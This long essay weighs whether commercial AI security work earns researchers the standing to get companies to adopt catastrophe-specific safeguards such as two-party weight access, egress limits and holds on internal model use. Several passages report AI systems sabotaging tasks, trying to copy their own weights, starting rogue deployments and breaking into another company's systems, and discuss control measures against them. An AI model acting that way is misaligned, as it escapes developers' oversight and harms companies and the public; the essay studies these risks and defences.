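# Does commercial AI security work lead companies to adopt safeguards against catastrophe? A test and the record from 2023 to 2026

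## The claim and the safeguards it concerns

Companies that develop advanced AI models pay for security for much the same reasons as other technology firms. They hold customers' data and valuable trade secrets, and businesses hesitate to buy an AI product that a stranger can hijack. Some researchers whose main worry is an AI catastrophe do this kind of work. They build defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system that reads the text obeys them. They also attack a company's products on its behalf to find weaknesses (red-teaming), control who can reach which systems, or monitor AI agents that write software. All of this is commercial security work, meaning work that companies would pay for anyway to satisfy customers or protect their business.

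Some of these researchers value commercial security work mainly because they hope the standing they gain will later help them persuade AI companies to adopt catastrophe-specific measures. These are safeguards that aim at very large harms and whose cost or design goes beyond what ordinary commercial interest explains. Conversion happens when influence gained through commercial security work causes a company to adopt such a measure that it would otherwise have adopted later or not at all. The safeguards most at issue are controls on the models a company uses internally, defences against AI systems that run outside the developer's control, and rules that stop anyone from reaching a model's core files alone.

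### Five links

The claim is a chain:

1. Researchers do commercial security work.
2. The work earns them standing, such as a job, a contract, access to systems or a say in decisions.
3. They use that standing to press for a catastrophe-specific measure.
4. The company adopts the measure because of them, or adopts it sooner.
5. The measure survives when it becomes costly.

All five links have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a good record on one link is weak evidence for the claim.

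It is easy to check that researchers do commercial security work, but harder to check where their standing comes from. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess the company's models and safeguards from within. These organisations certainly have access, but they could have gained it through a reputation for research rather than through commercial work.

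Standing can also make people more careful about what they press for. METR evaluates AI companies' models from outside and depends on good working relations with the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the AI agents inside four leading companies, METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting the redactions the companies wanted.

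A safeguard's adoption supports the claim only if the researchers influenced the decision, and its survival supports the claim only if somebody had a reason to drop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. A safeguard this disruptive will meet more opposition than a rule about passwords.

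### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, they are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training, pays only to run the model, and can use it without monitoring or restrictions. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

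Two-party access means that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares it to a bank vault that opens only when two people turn two keys. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which an employee who needs the weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

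An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It relies on the files being huge. For example, one terabyte takes about thirteen minutes to leave over a ten-gigabit line, but eleven and a half days under a cap of one megabyte a second, which gives the security team time to notice.

RAND also drew up a scale for how well a company protects its weights, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

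| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | A measure that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
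| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since turned SL3 into a checklist of 262 controls. They are adapted from a general US government catalogue, and a company could put them in place within six to twelve months.

Companies publish safety frameworks, policies that specify which dangerous capabilities require protections like these. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, requires stronger protection against theft and misuse for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. The first frameworks date from September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with one in 2025.

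OpenAI (2026) writes that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. This does not show that the practices go beyond the company's business interest, because OpenAI might want them for its own protection.

### The AI system as an insider

An insider threat is harm from a person or AI system that already has authorised access. For example, Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.

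Researchers have only recently extended the concept of insider risk to AI systems. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as any person whose conduct betrays an organisation's trust and could do harm, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reach the same conclusion from US government definitions, which they reduce to two elements, authorised access and damaging use of that access. AI models now have access to classified military networks, and in experiments models have sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

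Martin and Mercer doubt whether it makes sense to speak of a model betraying anyone, and suggest that what looks like calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction. This matters little for security, because the official American definition of insider threat covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A careless employee already counts, and a model with no intentions at all could count too. A better reason for caution is that personnel security is not well established even for humans. Martin and Mercer call the field immature and note that many of its practices have little empirical support.

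The idea also has a commercial market. Early in 2025 Martin and Mercer found hardly anyone thinking seriously about AI insiders. By November of that year Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) was warning businesses that some of the AI agents in their workplaces might turn against them, and recommending staff training and approved spaces for experiments. A company that describes its models as insiders is therefore not necessarily concerned about catastrophe.

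Insider risk from AI is greatest where models have the most access, which for an AI developer is often inside the company itself. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats it as the middle of three stages, after research in closed test environments and before release to outsiders. Internal use is already extensive. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Problems can also appear first at this stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model in limited internal use after it failed in new ways that earlier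 tests had missed.

A rogue deployment is a copy of a model running, inside or outside the company, where the developer's safety measures do not apply. METR concluded that the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected agents to be able to make them substantially more robust within months.

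### One access rule against several threats

Under the two-party rule, an engineer who wants to sell the weights must find a colleague willing to approve the request. So must a criminal who has stolen the engineer's account, or a misaligned AI agent (one pursuing a goal its developers did not intend) that works with the engineer's permissions. Nobody has to work out in advance which of the three is behind the request. RAND makes part of this point about SL3, where defences against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders. Treating the model as an insider extends the point to the AI agent.

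Anthropic's 2025 controls are an imperfect defense against a misaligned model. The standard under which Anthropic announced them left "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, defined as those with standing access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. A model with such access would seem to be excluded too. Anthropic was also already using Claude to help review routine code changes, and a second reviewer offers less protection against a misaligned model if it is a copy of that model.

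Still, the overlap is large, which is good for safety but makes the claim harder to test. Suppose a company hires a safety researcher to defend its products against prompt injection, and a year later it introduces two-party access. The claim predicts this, but the company might have done the same simply to keep thieves and competitors away from files that cost a hundred million dollars to produce. RAND observes that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. The company's stated reasons will not show which explanation is right, because "we want to protect our weights from insiders" is a true and sufficient reason in either case.

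Another possibility, easily confused with conversion, is that the researcher built the access system as part of the paid job. Commercial work would then have produced the safeguard directly, without anyone needing to use influence. That would be a good argument for doing commercial security work, but evidence that this happened would not show that standing turns into safeguards nobody was paying for.

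### How far each measure exceeds commercial need

Business motives explain some of these safeguards much better than others, so the solution is to focus mostly on the ones they explain poorly.

Two-party access is among the most ordinary of these safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that major technology companies already used it widely against advanced attackers and insiders, and that even young AI companies without large resources could implement it. People who worry about catastrophe want it too, but it hardly counts as catastrophe-specific by the definition above. Its adoption by AI companies, including Anthropic, would be expected whether or not the claim is true.

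Monitoring of internal AI agents goes somewhat further. Any firm that lets agents change its software has reason to monitor them, but the scale of OpenAI's monitoring may be unusual. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing load of its safety monitoring during development at about 20%. A company that feared only leaks and broken code would probably do less monitoring.

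Egress limits are harder to rank. When Anthropic listed its main new controls in 2025, it described many of them as best practice at other security-conscious organisations but singled out egress limits as "more unique, experimental". RAND's benchmark includes hardware limits on output only at SL4, and its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought rate limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to normal work. An ordinary firm has little reason to adopt such a disputed control. But the limits protect valuable property, so there is always some commercial motive to adopt them, and one could reasonably rank them level with monitoring at OpenAI's scale.

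Of these safeguards, delaying internal use of a model until it passes a safety review is the hardest to explain by ordinary business interest. Customers don't see the delay, and the company goes without its best tool in the meantime. In the April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a new step of this kind. For 24 hours, it kept the model out of internal tools in which the model could act on its own, while staff tested it for signs of misalignment. Anthropic had put earlier models into internal use as soon as evaluations during training suggested they were ready. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases.

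A commercial explanation remains possible even here. Anthropic's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company's own interests from inside its systems, an aim any business would understand. Holding a model for a single day also causes little delay. The check was coarse and missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, which came to light only in later, monitored internal use. A longer hold, or the withdrawal of a model that staff already relied on, would be stronger evidence of a motive beyond business. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee on one such withdrawal, of a well-liked internal model, which set back the company's own progress.

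The ranking also changes over time. Before the summer of 2026, a company could treat a misbehaving internal model as a remote risk. Since July, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it has also had to consider lawsuits and lost customers. A hold on internal use that went well beyond commercial need in 2024 may be closer to ordinary prudence by the end of 2026, so when a company adopted a safeguard matters as much as which safeguard it adopted.

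## The theoretical arguments for and against the claim

People who hope that commercial security work will help prevent a catastrophe often combine two ideas. The first, transfer, is that a tool designed for paying customers may also work against a dangerous AI system. The second, influence, is that a researcher who has solved problems a company cares about may be listened to on problems it cares about less.

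Transfer and influence can each occur without the other, and conversion depends on influence. An engineer who builds an excellent monitoring system and then leaves the company has achieved transfer without influence. A head of security whose product work is useless against a misaligned model might still persuade the board to delay the model's internal use.

Transfer has a detailed published defence. Researchers have argued for parts of the case for influence, usually while making some other point, but nobody appears to have defended in print the whole chain from commercial work through standing to a catastrophe-specific measure. The case therefore has to be assembled from the arguments of people who might not endorse all of it.

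### Techniques that carry over

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for transfer in *The case for AGI safety products*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. Candidates include tools for testing models, monitoring and controlling agents, and studying what happens inside a model (interpretability). Hobbhahn has a stake in this, since Apollo was becoming a for-profit company and building such a product when he wrote.

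For Hobbhahn, the main question is how closely customers' demands match the work that reduces extreme risk. If they match well enough, the market gives a safety company faster and better feedback than it could get from research alone. If they don't, he thinks such a company is "an actively bad idea", because its income will pull it towards less useful work.

A good match requires today's AI systems to resemble the dangerous ones of the future. Hobbhahn expects future systems to use the same basic approach as today's, with more training and some breakthroughs in memory and learning. He admits that his argument depends heavily on this assumption. It should not convince anyone who thinks that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of theoretical progress.

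The customers' problems must also resemble the catastrophic ones. Hobbhahn thinks that in many ways they don't, but he describes two exceptions. Sometimes both problems require the same method, so a company with a well-calibrated monitor for one kind of failure can easily adapt it to another. Sometimes one safeguard protects against both. His example is access control, which protects a company against malicious insiders and outsiders and would also help against misaligned models.

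The example supports transfer, but companies already want access control, so no influence is needed. Hobbhahn's favourite candidate is safety monitoring. He expects substantial transfer and broad demand there, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

Hobbhahn also warns that companies can get "pulled sideways". A company that starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers may find that they will pay more for tests of their models' capabilities and for environments to train them in. Or AI developers may be too small a market, and the company may drift towards ordinary business customers whose problems have no clear connection to catastrophe.

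This would be hard to notice from the inside. Hobbhahn observes that almost any decision that trades safety for profit can be defended as better for safety in the long run. For example, selling capability tests might help the organisation grow and let it spend more on safety. Some of these arguments will be true, but motivated reasoning, a risk he says applies to him too, makes it hard to tell which.

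This warning applies even more strongly to the argument from influence. One can justify almost any commercial project by saying it will earn standing to use later, and because the benefit comes later, the project's results never disprove the claim. One can at least test the argument from transfer by trying the tool on a misbehaving model.

### Standing that carries over

Hobbhahn mentions influence only briefly, suggesting that mission-driven companies could set norms and standards that affect other companies. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* went further, arguing that founders are wrong to start from AGI safety and then look for a profitable product. The commenter thinks they should build whatever sells, change direction as often as necessary, and return a year later with far more capital and a large team to build something safer.

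This argument is similar to the influence claim but relies on money instead of standing. It assumes that the founders will still want to return, and that their investors and staff will let them. The commenter argued that incentives change as a company grows. That is surely right, but the incentives could change in either direction.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has come closer than most insiders to stating the influence claim. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he stressed the value of common ground between what colleagues care about today and what will matter for AGI safety. Colleagues who want a technique for their own reasons will help get it adopted. Once it is in use, the company has a precedent, experience and working infrastructure. A safety team can then ask for a small addition to the existing system,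 which is much easier than asking for a whole new component, and easier still if the team has already written the code.

A company might use a monitor to read users' requests and block attempts at cybercrime. Nanda says the people who decide whether to use such a tool will ask whether it works, how often it interferes with harmless requests, what it costs to run, and how hard it is to install. A team that has answered those questions for the cybercrime monitor has done much of the work needed for a second monitor that looks for sabotage by the model itself.

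However, the company adopts the second monitor mainly because it has become easy to add. Nobody there needs to have become more worried about catastrophe or more trusting of the team. It would be about as easy to add if everyone who built the first monitor had left. So this part of Nanda's argument supports something between transfer and influence.

Nanda also described influence in the full sense when he told 80,000 Hours that a person can have a lot of impact as a "neutral, trusted technical advisor" to decision-makers. He credited his manager, Rohin Shah, with making DeepMind safer largely in this way. But the trust he described comes from competence and good judgement. He wants safety staff to dismiss scaremongering so that colleagues listen when something is worrying. None of this requires commercial security work. A researcher thinking of spending two years on prompt injection should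 compare the trust it would earn with what two years of good safety research would earn.

Most technical staff may not be well placed to use such trust. The interviewer told Nanda that Beth Barnes of METR was more pessimistic. She had talked with many people who joined AI companies hoping to affect big decisions, but who spent most of their time on research and did not necessarily have the skills for internal politics. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said that most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind do it by producing research that helps a few senior colleagues argue for changes. If so, the standing of those colleagues matters much more than that of the average safety researcher.

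### Ten people with little standing

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris considers what people with very little political capital could achieve inside an AI company. He imagines a company in a great hurry, whose leaders sometimes talk about AI risk but don't take misaligned models seriously, while ten of its employees do. The company lets staff start their own projects, so the ten have some freedom, but they can only try to make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire.

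Their safeguards must therefore use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards must also demand very little of people outside the team, because the company will roll back anything that makes those people's work harder. The team can run a complicated system as long as only they have to deal with the complexity. Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from the company.

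If he is right, a company may adopt some useful safeguards even if no one has earned much influence. Conversion would then matter only for safeguards that cost more or disturb more people.

Shah, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, disagreed about how much such a team could do. He said there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone else's work undisturbed, because production systems are complex and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers move on once a system only just works, and that anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Someone replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated.

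Shah allowed one possible exception, monitoring a company's internal AI systems by reviewing their activity afterwards. This would still burden some people, but probably not many, especially if the team combined it with analyses that the company found useful for other reasons. Commercially useful work would then help offset the burden of a safeguard, much as in Nanda's account.

The commenters also doubted that the team would get 3% of the computing power. Ten people among about a thousand researchers would be 1% of the staff, so they might be expected to get 1%. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure argued that some of the team's requests, such as monitoring internal use, would be easy to justify from several points of view. Shah guessed 0.3%, because he thought the company would value the team's work less than other research. But he didn't think the number mattered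 much, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Access to information may be a bigger problem. A commenter worried that the company would keep its teams apart, so that the ten could not see what the riskiest projects were doing, or that it would stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it saw them as troublemakers. Shah replied that poor information flow needs no deliberate policy, because it is normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people.

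Shah's objection partly supports the influence claim and partly weakens it. If nearly every useful safeguard disturbs somebody, standing matters more, because a team without it will achieve very little, but each safeguard will also use up more of it.

### Better techniques or a larger budget

Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, later examined the underlying model in Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Redwood studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned. In the tradeoff model, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either develop better techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or increase the safety budget, meaning the sacrifice the developer is willing to make.

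Getting companies to adopt better safety techniques takes relatively little influence. In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made the optimistic case that companies can get very large safety benefits at very small cost if they choose their techniques well. Other companies would then adopt the same techniques because they are cheap.

Standing matters more for the budget. The clearest case in Redwood Research's account is direct negotiation, for example by a valuable employee who could threaten to quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employee chooses which ones. A sensible employee will choose those that reduce risk the most per unit of cost.

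An invented example shows how much depends on what the standing achieves. Suppose a company will accept a burden of 100 points a year from security and safety together, counting staff time, computing power and delay. Commercial security accounts for 90 points and catastrophe-specific measures for 10. Each catastrophe-specific point reduces catastrophic risk by one unit, and each commercial point reduces it by a tenth of a unit through transfer. The total reduction is 19 units.

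Now some safety researchers do excellent work on the company's product security, and their standing rises.

| Result | Commercial points | Catastrophe-specific points | Units of risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90 | 10 | 19 |
| The budget grows by 10 and the researchers direct the increase | 90 | 20 | 29 |
| The budget grows by 10 and product security gets the increase | 100 | 10 | 20 |
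| The budget stays the same and product work takes up more of it | 95 | 5 | 14.5 |

The influence claim predicts the result with 29 units. Hobbhahn's warning about getting pulled sideways is closer to the result with 14.5, in which managers are so pleased with the researchers that they keep giving them product problems. A larger budget isn't enough either, because if the increase goes to product security, the researchers' success has done almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

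If the only possible results were 29 and 14.5 units, the researchers would need about a 31% chance of the better one to come out ahead on average. More transfer would lower that threshold. If each commercial point reduced catastrophic risk by 0.8 units instead of 0.1, losing five points to product work would lower the total by only one unit, and a 9% chance would be enough. Someone who believes strongly in transfer can therefore be fairly doubtful about influence and still expect a gain. Better techniques could also raise the total to 29 units, without a larger budget, if they made the original 10 catastrophe-specific points twice as effective.

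The example assumes that the company spends its catastrophe-specific points on whatever reduces risk the most. Redwood Research argues that this assumption often fails when the pressure for safety comes from third parties, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. To satisfy them, the company will prefer safeguards that are easy to explain and verify, or that a particular group happens to like, and these may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. External risk assessors have a similar problem, because they need to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience.

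In such cases, it makes little sense to speak of a general safety budget to increase. Shlegeris suggests either pressing for particular, politically feasible measures, or increasing the company's motivation to reduce risk and then trying to steer that motivation away from safety theatre. Standing might be quite useful for the steering. A company that has to do something about AI risk to satisfy a regulator may well ask its trusted security staff what to do. The staff would then influence which safeguard the company adopted, but the regulator would be the reason it adopted one, so this would be only a partial case of conversion.

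In the Redwood Research piece, Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few insiders implementing techniques that take little money or effort will be an important source of safety. But he is "less into this theory of change" than when he wrote *Ten people on the inside*, and more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that thinking from the companies' perspective has biased him towards asking what people can do with weak influence, at the expense of asking how to cause major changes.

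This is some evidence against the more modest versions of the claim, since he had good reason to want the insider approach to work, but it is not evidence against influence in general. Bigger sacrifices would require more influence, though perhaps from a different source. One source Shlegeris recommends is evidence of the risk itself, which can persuade a developer who shares the researcher's values but not their beliefs, and the developer may even be grateful for it.

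### Work that companies would fund anyway

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), challenges the value of commercially useful safety work. AI companies have business reasons to invest in safety, because it improves their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to the business than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable.

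Suppose a company would spend $10 million on defences against prompt injection, and a charity provides $2 million worth for free. The company can cut its own spending to $8 million. Its products are as secure as they would have been anyway, and it has $2 million more for other things, probably including more capable models. The same reasoning applies to an employee, since the company would have hired somebody else to do the job. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned governments and charities in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) that alignment work which mainly makes AI systems more useful might only replace work that companies would have done themselves.

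This objection is weaker against influence than against transfer. Even if the company would have hired somebody to secure its coding agents, it may matter that the person in the job worries about catastrophe and has a say in how the company uses its next model. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* similarly considers it important that people who care about existential safety do the safety work at AI companies, partly so that the companies don't just hide problems. It also counts improving colleagues' thinking as a fine reason to work there. But if the work itself adds almost nothing, nearly the whole case for doing it has to rest on changing colleagues' minds or doing the job unusually well.

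Nanda rejects the view of companies that the objection depends on, which is that they already do anything that makes money and allow nothing that doesn't. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to assume this but now considers it badly wrong. Financial markets are full of people paid to find inefficiencies, he argues, but companies generally have nobody looking for missed opportunities across the whole business, least of all in safety. Without a safety team, even some measures that nobody opposes wouldn't happen for a very long time.

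Wiblin asked whether companies would do commercially useful safety work anyway. Nanda replied that the difference is in depth and preparation time. He said that once a problem becomes urgent, a company will use the most proven solution, usually training the model on more examples of good behaviour. Nanda doesn't expect this to work for deception, so he wants other tools to be ready before the company needs them.

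Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic about the market and argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is compatible with Nanda's view, since commercial pressure could ensure that a company eventually works on a problem while specialists determine how early and how well. The displacement would then be partial, and the company in the example above might cut its spending by $1 million instead of $2 million.

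Nanda's reply is probably weaker now than when he gave it in 2025. Since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, companies have had much stronger business reasons to look for the problems that he said they overlooked. The equilibrium post itself says that commercial incentives for work relevant to existential risk were quite low until recently, and that ignoring displacement had not done much harm by then. So people who took up commercial security work in 2024 had a better answer to the objection than people who take it up now.

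### Success that makes things worse

Beyond the displacement objection, which concerns work that makes no difference, some critics worry that commercially useful safety work could do harm.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* compares society's response to AI risk to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort makes failures rarer, so people worry less and the effort falls again. Researchers who prevent today's failures may therefore only reduce the effort others would have made. They may also prevent the kind of alarming but limited accident that could lead to an international treaty.

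The post divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems can't take over the world even without control measures. In the second, they could take over, but control measures would prevent it. In the third, control measures no longer suffice, and safety depends on what the systems are disposed to do. On this view, companies would ideally leave control and security measures off in the first phase, so that warning signs stay visible, and switch them on in the second.

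This objection goes further than displacement, because it applies even if conversion works perfectly. A researcher who used their credibility to get internal controls adopted in the first phase might have done harm.

The timing makes this advice very hard to follow, though. The post's author does not know how long companies need to put control measures in place or when the second phase will begin, and says that it could be soon. METR's finding that AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026 adds to that concern. A company risks a catastrophe if it waits too long and loses some warning signs if it acts too early. Monitoring can also create warning signs, because a company that watches its internal models will discover misbehaviour that it would otherwise have missed, but what outsiders learn of it depends on what the company discloses.

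The philosopher and computer scientist Wei Dai raises a related concern in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems are legible, so company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow the use of an AI system until they are solved. Others are obscure, and leaders may deploy a system without solving them. Solving the legible problems therefore leads companies to deploy a dangerous system sooner, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Guest and colleagues describe a similar "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

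Problems that customers pay to solve are among the most legible. For example, a business that can't trust an AI agent with its email because of prompt injection won't give the agent much to do. If prompt injection were solved, businesses would use more agents and give them more access, even if the agents had other flaws.

Several readers of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders wait for safety problems to be solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued more generally that safety work leads people to take more risk only if fear of accidents was holding them back. This reader saw no such restraint in AI development, and reasoned that if developers are already moving as fast as they can, making their systems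 safer is good, with no added risk-taking to offset the benefit.

That reply was stronger before 2026. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and says that its safety requirements slow its releases, so better safeguards could now remove some restraint. But Wei Dai's argument also suggests a good use for standing. He thinks the most important task is to make obscure problems legible, and one of his readers noted that a person could do this by joining Anthropic and explaining the problems to colleagues. A researcher whom colleagues already trust on ordinary security might do this well, provided the researcher gets round to the obscure problems.

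### Where commercial incentives run out

Protection against foreign governments is the clearest case of a safeguard that commercial incentives don't explain. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, made this case in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought existing incentives might take companies to SL3 on RAND's scale, and some perhaps to SL4. He considered it very unlikely that incentives alone would take any company to SL5, the highest level. His informed guess was that most companies were then between SL2 and SL3.

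The main obstacle is cost. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research and development might take up to five years, and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. He described both figures as uncertain. But even if the true cost were only a third of his guess, or about 11% of the budget, a company that paid it would be at a serious disadvantage against competitors that didn't. Each company would like the whole industry to be secure but has reason to let the others pay for it.

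Even a government with strong incentives to protect its secrets may fail to do so. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, a project with more than $50 billion of intellectual property, by first breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. An AI developer also depends on many suppliers, so attackers could get in through them even if the developer's own security were good.

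Ladish's estimates are from 2024, and the commercial case for security has grown stronger since then. His guess about SL3 still looks reasonable, given RAND's newer estimate that a company could reach SL3 within a year. The argument about SL5 does not depend much on the exact figures, because a company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm. If a stolen model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders.

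The standing of a few security researchers seems unlikely to close a gap of this size. They might persuade a company to accept slower access to the weights, or a few days' delay before it uses a new model. It would probably be much harder to persuade it to spend a large part of its budget on a threat that its competitors ignore, and Ladish himself looked to a partnership between government and industry. The influence claim is most plausible for safeguards that a company would not adopt for business reasons alone but could adopt without falling far behind its competitors.

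## Which observations would support or undermine the claim

To find out whether influence has ever produced a safeguard of this kind, we have to explain why a particular company made a particular decision. We can't observe the same company both with and without worried researchers on its product security team. Political scientists have the same problem when they ask why a war ended or a law passed. One of their methods is process tracing, the close study of evidence from within a single case to judge between rival explanations.

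Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, applies the method to the very similar question of whether one organisation has influenced another's strategy. Befani advises against testing broad statements about influence and recommends testing something narrow, such as whether an institution used a certain document to write a certain section of its strategy. "Commercial security work leads to safeguards" is too broad, because almost any record would fit it. A testable version would name the people, their paid work, the measure and the date. For example, the claim could be that the team behind a company's prompt-injection defences asked in March for a hold on internal use of new models, and that the company introduced the hold in June because this team had asked.

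### Four kinds of evidence

Some evidence matters a lot if we find it but little if we don't, and for other evidence the reverse is true. Process tracers have named the four possible combinations, and *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) sets them out.

A straw-in-the-wind observation strengthens or weakens the claim only slightly. For example, a company might put a researcher known for worrying about catastrophe in charge of product security, then adopt a catastrophe-specific measure a year later. This is what we would expect to see if conversion had occurred, but it could also be a coincidence.

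An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay credible, though passing proves little. For conversion, a good hoop test is whether the commercial security staff asked for the measure before the company decided on it. If they learned of it from the announcement, they probably didn't cause it, but even if they asked, the company may already have been planning it. Failing the test doesn't entirely rule out conversion either. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that decision-makers sometimes give a powerful group what it wants before it asks, to avoid a confrontation, and thinks the European Commission probably anticipates farm lobbies in this way. Managers could do the same for a security team they need to keep.

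An internal decision record that names the commercial security team as the reason for a safeguard would strongly support the claim. Failing to find such a record would mean little, because companies rarely publish them.

Doubly decisive evidence counts heavily whether it turns out for or against the claim. An outside investigator would have such evidence if they had the company's complete file on the decision. If the security team's standing mattered, the file should contain the team's request and the managers' reasons for agreeing. If these are missing, something else probably explains the measure. The file might contain the same record as in the smoking-gun example, and the only difference would be the investigator's access.

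These labels are rough. Bennett once wrote that passing a hoop test was necessary for an explanation to survive and that a smoking gun was sufficient to confirm one. He has since withdrawn "necessary" and "sufficient" as too categorical, because a better explanation may always exist, some evidence is always out of reach, and people make mistakes in measuring the rest. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the labels because evidence differs in strength by degree. Published examples support this view. Befani's straw in the wind is 4.7 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false, while Bennett's smoking gun is only 4 times as likely. The labels are useful for planning what to look for, but weighing the evidence requires numbers.

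### Five rival explanations

It also requires definite alternatives. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other plausible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other plausible killer is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, to judge how surprising a safeguard would be if the claim is false, we have to ask what else might have produced it.

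The company might have adopted the measure for at least five other reasons. It might have acted out of ordinary business interest, in response to an incident, or under pressure from law and government. Its leaders might have believed in the danger all along, or researchers who never did commercial security work might have persuaded them.

*Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) suggests a way to tell such causes apart. Different causes can produce the same general outcome, but its features usually depend on which cause produced it. If the Great Recession helped Europe's populist parties, for example, they should have gained support soon after 2008 and done best in the regions that suffered most. An investigator can likewise check a safeguard's features, such as its timing, who proposed it, what it costs and which companies have it.

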